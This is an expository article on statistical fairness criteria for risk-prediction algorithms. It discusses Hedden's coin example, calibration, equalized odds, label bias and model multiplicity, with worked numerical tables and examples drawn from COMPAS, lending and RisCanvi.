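In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that calibration within groups is the only one of eleven common criteria that fairness might require. Hedden describes a predictor that is clearly fair and checks which criteria it violates, since fairness cannot require those.

Everyone in a population gets a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads. Everyone then goes at random to room A or room B. The predictor uses each coin's label as the person's score and predicts heads if the label is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other predictor could do better. Hedden supposes that the coins land as often as their labels imply, with these results:

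| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Average score of people whose coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coin lands tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| False omission rate | 12.5% | 40% |
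| False-positive rate ÷ false-negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

The base rates are equal, but the predictor still violates all ten of the other criteria because the results of Room A's coins are easier to predict.

Ruling out the alternatives does not establish that fairness requires calibration. Hedden argues that it does because, if the same score were different evidence about members of different groups, the predictor would seem to treat people differently because of their group. Hedden adds that fairness may require only sufficiency, and that even calibration is probably not enough. A fair predictor might also have to ignore group membership, which can conflict with calibration. If the coins had no labels, but everyone in room A had a coin with a 10% chance of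 heads and everyone in room B had one with a 30% chance, only a predictor that used the room could be calibrated in both rooms. In that case, Hedden would give up the requirement to ignore the room.

### Replies to Hedden

Because Hedden assigns the rooms at random, every disparity between them is due to luck, which cannot explain the disparities in Broward County. Dividing ProPublica's defendants into two groups at random would almost never produce a gap as large as the one between false-positive rates of 45% and 23%. The gap must be connected with race, whether through policing, past disadvantage or the score itself. Hedden accepts that people differ from coins in these respects and that violating a criterion can be evidence of unfairness, but argues that the violation is not unfair in itself.

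*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarizes a reply in which Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin labelled 0.75 has that chance of landing heads whoever holds it, but a defendant's score of 0.7 is the reoffending rate among people with similar records, so it depends on which facts the developer chose to use.

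Hu (2024) builds a broader objection on this dependence in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score that is calibrated for some of them will be miscalibrated for others. In the running example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 reoffend in both groups. Suppose half of these people in each group are under 25, and 90% of the younger half and 50% of the older half reoffend. A 40-year-old in group 1 with a score of 0.7 then has a risk of 70% if judged by group, but 50% if judged by age. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hu argues that Hedden and others assume, without giving a reason, that the group they chose to check determines what an individual's score means.

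Only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every possible group, because the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong are themselves a possible group. Hu finds the same problem in other group criteria, so the problem is not a reason to favour equalized odds over calibration. It also limits the practical argument about judges, since a judge who knows the defendant's age may still have a good reason to adjust a score that is calibrated by race.

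*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* compares algorithms with ordinary hiring, which we do not judge unfairly biased merely because it lacks calibration. If that is right, it is hard to see why an algorithm should face a stricter test. But people rarely measure whether interviewers' ratings are calibrated, so perhaps they don't complain because they lack the data.

In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a substitute for calibration called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, but unlike calibration and base rate tracking, Spanning is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases.

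### How a lender can discriminate with calibrated scores

Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse loans to Black applicants. Within each neighbourhood, Black and white applicants default equally often, but Black applicants tend to live where defaults are more common. The bank therefore scores everyone by neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in certain neighbourhoods.

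Suppose 80 Black and 20 white applicants live in the north of a city. In each group, 60% have a good credit history and a 10% risk of default, while the rest have a 60% risk. Another 20 Black and 80 white applicants live in the south, where everyone has a 10% risk. The bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so on average it makes money on anyone with a risk below 20%. If it looks only at neighbourhoods, it gives everyone in the north a score of 0.3 and everyone in the south a score of 0.1.

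| | Credit history and neighbourhood | Neighbourhood only |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 68 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| White applicants approved | 92 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Bank's expected profit | 80 | 50 |

Both sets of scores are calibrated within groups. By ignoring credit history, the bank turns away 48 Black and 12 white applicants who are as safe as anyone in the south. It also gives up three eighths of its profit, so Corbett-Davies and Goel classify the policy as taste-based discrimination, the economists' term for accepting a loss to avoid dealing with a group. A developer who forgot to include credit history would produce the same scores.

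Hiding information can also protect a favoured group. If the developer in the running example gave everyone in group 2 a score of 0.3, the group's base rate, and left group 1's scores alone, the court would detain 60 people from group 1 and nobody from group 2. Twenty people in group 2 would go free despite having the same 70% risk as the people detained, and accuracy would fall from 76% to 72%.

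An auditor who checks calibration only by race would approve the bank's score. A multicalibration test that included credit histories would catch the problem, because it would show that northern applicants with good histories default 10% of the time instead of 30%. The example does not refute Hedden, who treats calibration as at most one of several requirements, but it does undermine the claim that calibration proves a tool is fair.

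### Whether miscalibration leaves anyone worse off

Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that the answer depends on how people use the score. They equate unfairness with discrimination, which they define roughly as treating someone worse because they belong to a socially important group, through a type of act that makes members of that group worse off.

In Loi and Heitz's first case, Ann and Bob use a service that predicts whether they will enjoy a film. Each gains 1 from watching a film they like, loses 1 from watching a film they dislike and gets 0 from staying away, so they should watch any film they have more than a 50% chance of liking. If these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and Ann's scores equal them, she gains 0.25 per film on average. The scores are wrong for Bob and other men. If Bob's were 0.2 too high, for instance, he would watch any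 film he had more than a 30% chance of liking and gain only 0.21 on average. Loi and Heitz conclude that the service discriminates against men.

Calibration alone would not make Ann and Bob equally well off. If the service gave Bob a score of 0.5 for every film, his scores would be calibrated but he would gain nothing on average. Loi and Heitz assume that a calibrated score equals the true probability for each film, which is a much stronger property than calibration.

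In Loi and Heitz's second case, a judge applies different cutoffs to men and women so that both have the same error rates. The labels "high risk" and "low risk" are then not calibrated, because men and women with the same label reoffend at different rates. Loi and Heitz count only one harm, keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. Men and women who would not reoffend face that harm equally often, so neither sex is worse off and the judge does not discriminate.

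This conclusion depends on whose harm one averages. Under the most accurate equalized-odds rule for the running example, the court detains 24% of the non-reoffenders in each group. Because group 2 has more non-reoffenders, the court needlessly detains about 17 of the 100 people in group 2, compared with 12 of 100 in group 1. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that the equality can disappear when one averages over everyone in each group.

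### Error rates as a sign of unfairness

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defended error-rate comparisons in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). As Raghavan explains the argument, calibration tells people what to believe, while fairness concerns what they do. A judge who accepts that a defendant has a 30% risk of reoffending still has to decide whether that justifies detention. (The film case of Loi and Heitz suggests a limit to this distinction, since Bob's false beliefs lead directly to worse decisions.)

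Hellman focuses on the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which may indicate how a decision-maker weighs the two errors. If the ratio differs between groups, the decision-maker may care less about needlessly detaining members of one group. Hellman treats a difference as possible evidence of unfairness but does not require the ratios to be equal, so Hedden's coin example does not refute this view.

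For COMPAS, the false-positive rate divided by the false-negative rate is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.49 for white defendants. The court in the running example weighs both mistakes equally for everyone and uses a single cutoff, yet its ratios are 2.25 and 0.16 because the groups have different distributions of risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel object to other error rates for the same reason. An investigator would therefore have to compare the observed ratios with those a common cutoff would produce before suspecting a court of a double standard.

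Error rates also show who is harmed by a tool's mistakes, even if nobody applied a double standard. Raghavan quotes Nathan Srebro, one of the researchers who introduced equalized odds, as saying that the disadvantaged group is "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. That complaint is about the consequences for defendants, so it does not depend on what the decision-maker intended.

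### Rearrest and reoffending

So far, both sides have assumed that the recorded outcome is accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel call errors in the recorded data "label bias" and consider it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair prediction. A score calibrated to rearrest may be badly calibrated to reoffending if the police catch offenders in one group more often.

Suppose the records do not distinguish among 100 people in each of two groups, and the police arrest 80% of reoffenders in group 1 but only 50% of those in group 2.

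| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Are rearrested | 40% | 30% | 35% |

A developer who trains a tool on arrests and ignores group membership gives everyone a score of 0.35. According to the arrest records, this score is too low for group 1 and too high for group 2, so group 2 seems to have the stronger complaint. If the developer could observe reoffending instead, everyone would get 0.55, which is too high for group 1 and too low for group 2.

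Calibrating to arrests within each group makes the problem worse. The scores become 0.4 for group 1 and 0.3 for group 2, although group 2 reoffends more. With a cutoff of 0.35, the court would detain everyone in group 1 and release everyone in group 2.

In Broward County, a small difference in policing could change the result. Flores and colleagues found that 56% of Black and 53% of white defendants with medium scores were rearrested, which suggests that COMPAS slightly favoured Black defendants. But if every arrest followed a real offence, and the police were 6% more likely to arrest a Black reoffender than a white one, the two groups' true reoffending rates would be equal. The difference needed would be about 3% for high scores and 21% for low scores.

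Records of drug offences tend to overstate minorities' share of offenders, but records of other offences can understate it. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite a study in which the police were somewhat more likely to arrest white offenders than Black ones for robbery and assault.

Errors in the inputs are easier to repair than errors in the outcome data. If past drug arrests exaggerate the risk of Black defendants, a model that uses race as an input can learn to give those arrests less weight, provided that its outcome data are accurate. Recalibration cannot correct biased outcome data, because it adjusts the scores to match those data.

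Error rates calculated from arrests have the same defect, so the measurement objection does not by itself favour equalized odds. It does raise doubt about whether fairness constraints reduce utility. Raghavan describes work by Blum and Stangl, who found that, under certain assumptions about how data become biased, constraints such as equal error rates can make decisions more accurate when judged by actual behaviour.

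### Equally accurate models that disagree

Calibration also leaves open which of several good models a court should use. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied this problem with records from Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Their outcome was a return to prison within five years to serve a sentence for a new crime. They prefer this to rearrest, because an arrest is not a conviction and arrest rates often differ between groups. (Unequal policing can still affect it, since offenders whom the police never catch do not go back to prison.)

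Singh and Castillo collected 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 models made the same prediction for nearly 70% of these people. For a randomly chosen person, two randomly chosen models agreed 91% of the time. By their formula, 78 models with an error rate of 35%, about that of the models their search started from, could in the worst case agree as little as 54% of the time. Most disagreements concerned people close to the cutoff.

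A small example shows why calibration cannot settle these disagreements. Two models each use a different fact about the same 100 defendants, and each fact is true of half of them.

| | People | Actual risk | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts true | 25 | 90% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first true | 25 | 50% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Only the second true | 25 | 50% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Neither true | 25 | 10% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

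Both models are calibrated, and with a cutoff of 0.5 both lead to 70 correct decisions. If the same table describes each racial group, both are also calibrated within groups. Yet half of the defendants would go to jail under one model and go free under the other. A third model that used both facts would have more informative scores but would not increase the number of correct decisions, because the defendants on whom the first two models disagree have a risk of exactly 50%.

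Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the models assigns, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. In this example, the court would then detain only the 25 people with a 90% risk and would still be right 70 times. But the scores would no longer be calibrated, because 37% of the people with a score of 0.3 would reoffend. A developer who insisted on calibrated scores would have to reject the policy or recalibrate afterwards.

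In Catalonia, the policy lowered the false-positive rate from 43% to 28% and raised the false-negative rate from 17% to 31%, compared with the models at the start of the search. Overall accuracy rose from 65% to 71%, probably in part because the policy lowered scores that had been too high. Among people released from 2015 to 2018, the training data included only those who had already reoffended, because the others had not yet been free for five years. As a result, 55% of the people in the training data reoffended, compared with 29% in the test data.

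### Whether the criterion is the right question

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm alone cannot properly be called fair or unfair, because what happens to people depends on the whole organization that makes the decision. When Kentucky introduced risk assessment, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, mainly because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed cities. An auditor with only the scores and outcomes could not have discovered this.

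Narayanan also asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Some critics object to jailing anyone for a crime they have not yet committed, whatever the error rates. Narayanan cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that detention could be justified only for people with an extremely high risk of committing a serious crime, and that no existing tool can identify them. A court that accepted this would raise its cutoff. In the running example, the court detains nobody if the cutoff is above 0.7, so there is no disparity.

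*Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook Narayanan co-wrote, treats equal error rates as a meaningful diagnostic that can draw attention to a discriminatory system, but not as a constraint that a developer should impose.

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, objects that most fairness criteria reflect the decision-maker's interests. In Kasy's example, a company refuses to promote two Black employees because an algorithm correctly predicts that family responsibilities will limit their working hours. An economist would find no bias, since the algorithm maximizes profit as intended. Kasy would instead ask how the decisions affect the employees' welfare and how welfare is distributed between and within groups. Kasy also holds that the conflicts between criteria vanish when profits are maximized, but they do so only if prediction is nearly perfect. The court in the running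 example makes the best use of its imperfect score and still violates equalized odds.

Raghavan's survey found no consensus on which criterion should come first, and described several proposals to change how predictions are used. Mayson, for example, would treat a high score as a sign that someone needs support, not as a reason for blame. The impossibility theorems would still apply, but violating a fairness criterion may matter less when a high score leads to support.

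False positives and false negatives may also matter to different people. If the court in the running example offered everyone with a score of 0.7 a place in a job programme instead of detaining them, the false positives in group 1 would be people who received help they did not need. Group 2 would have the stronger complaint, because 53% of its members who go on to reoffend would get no offer.
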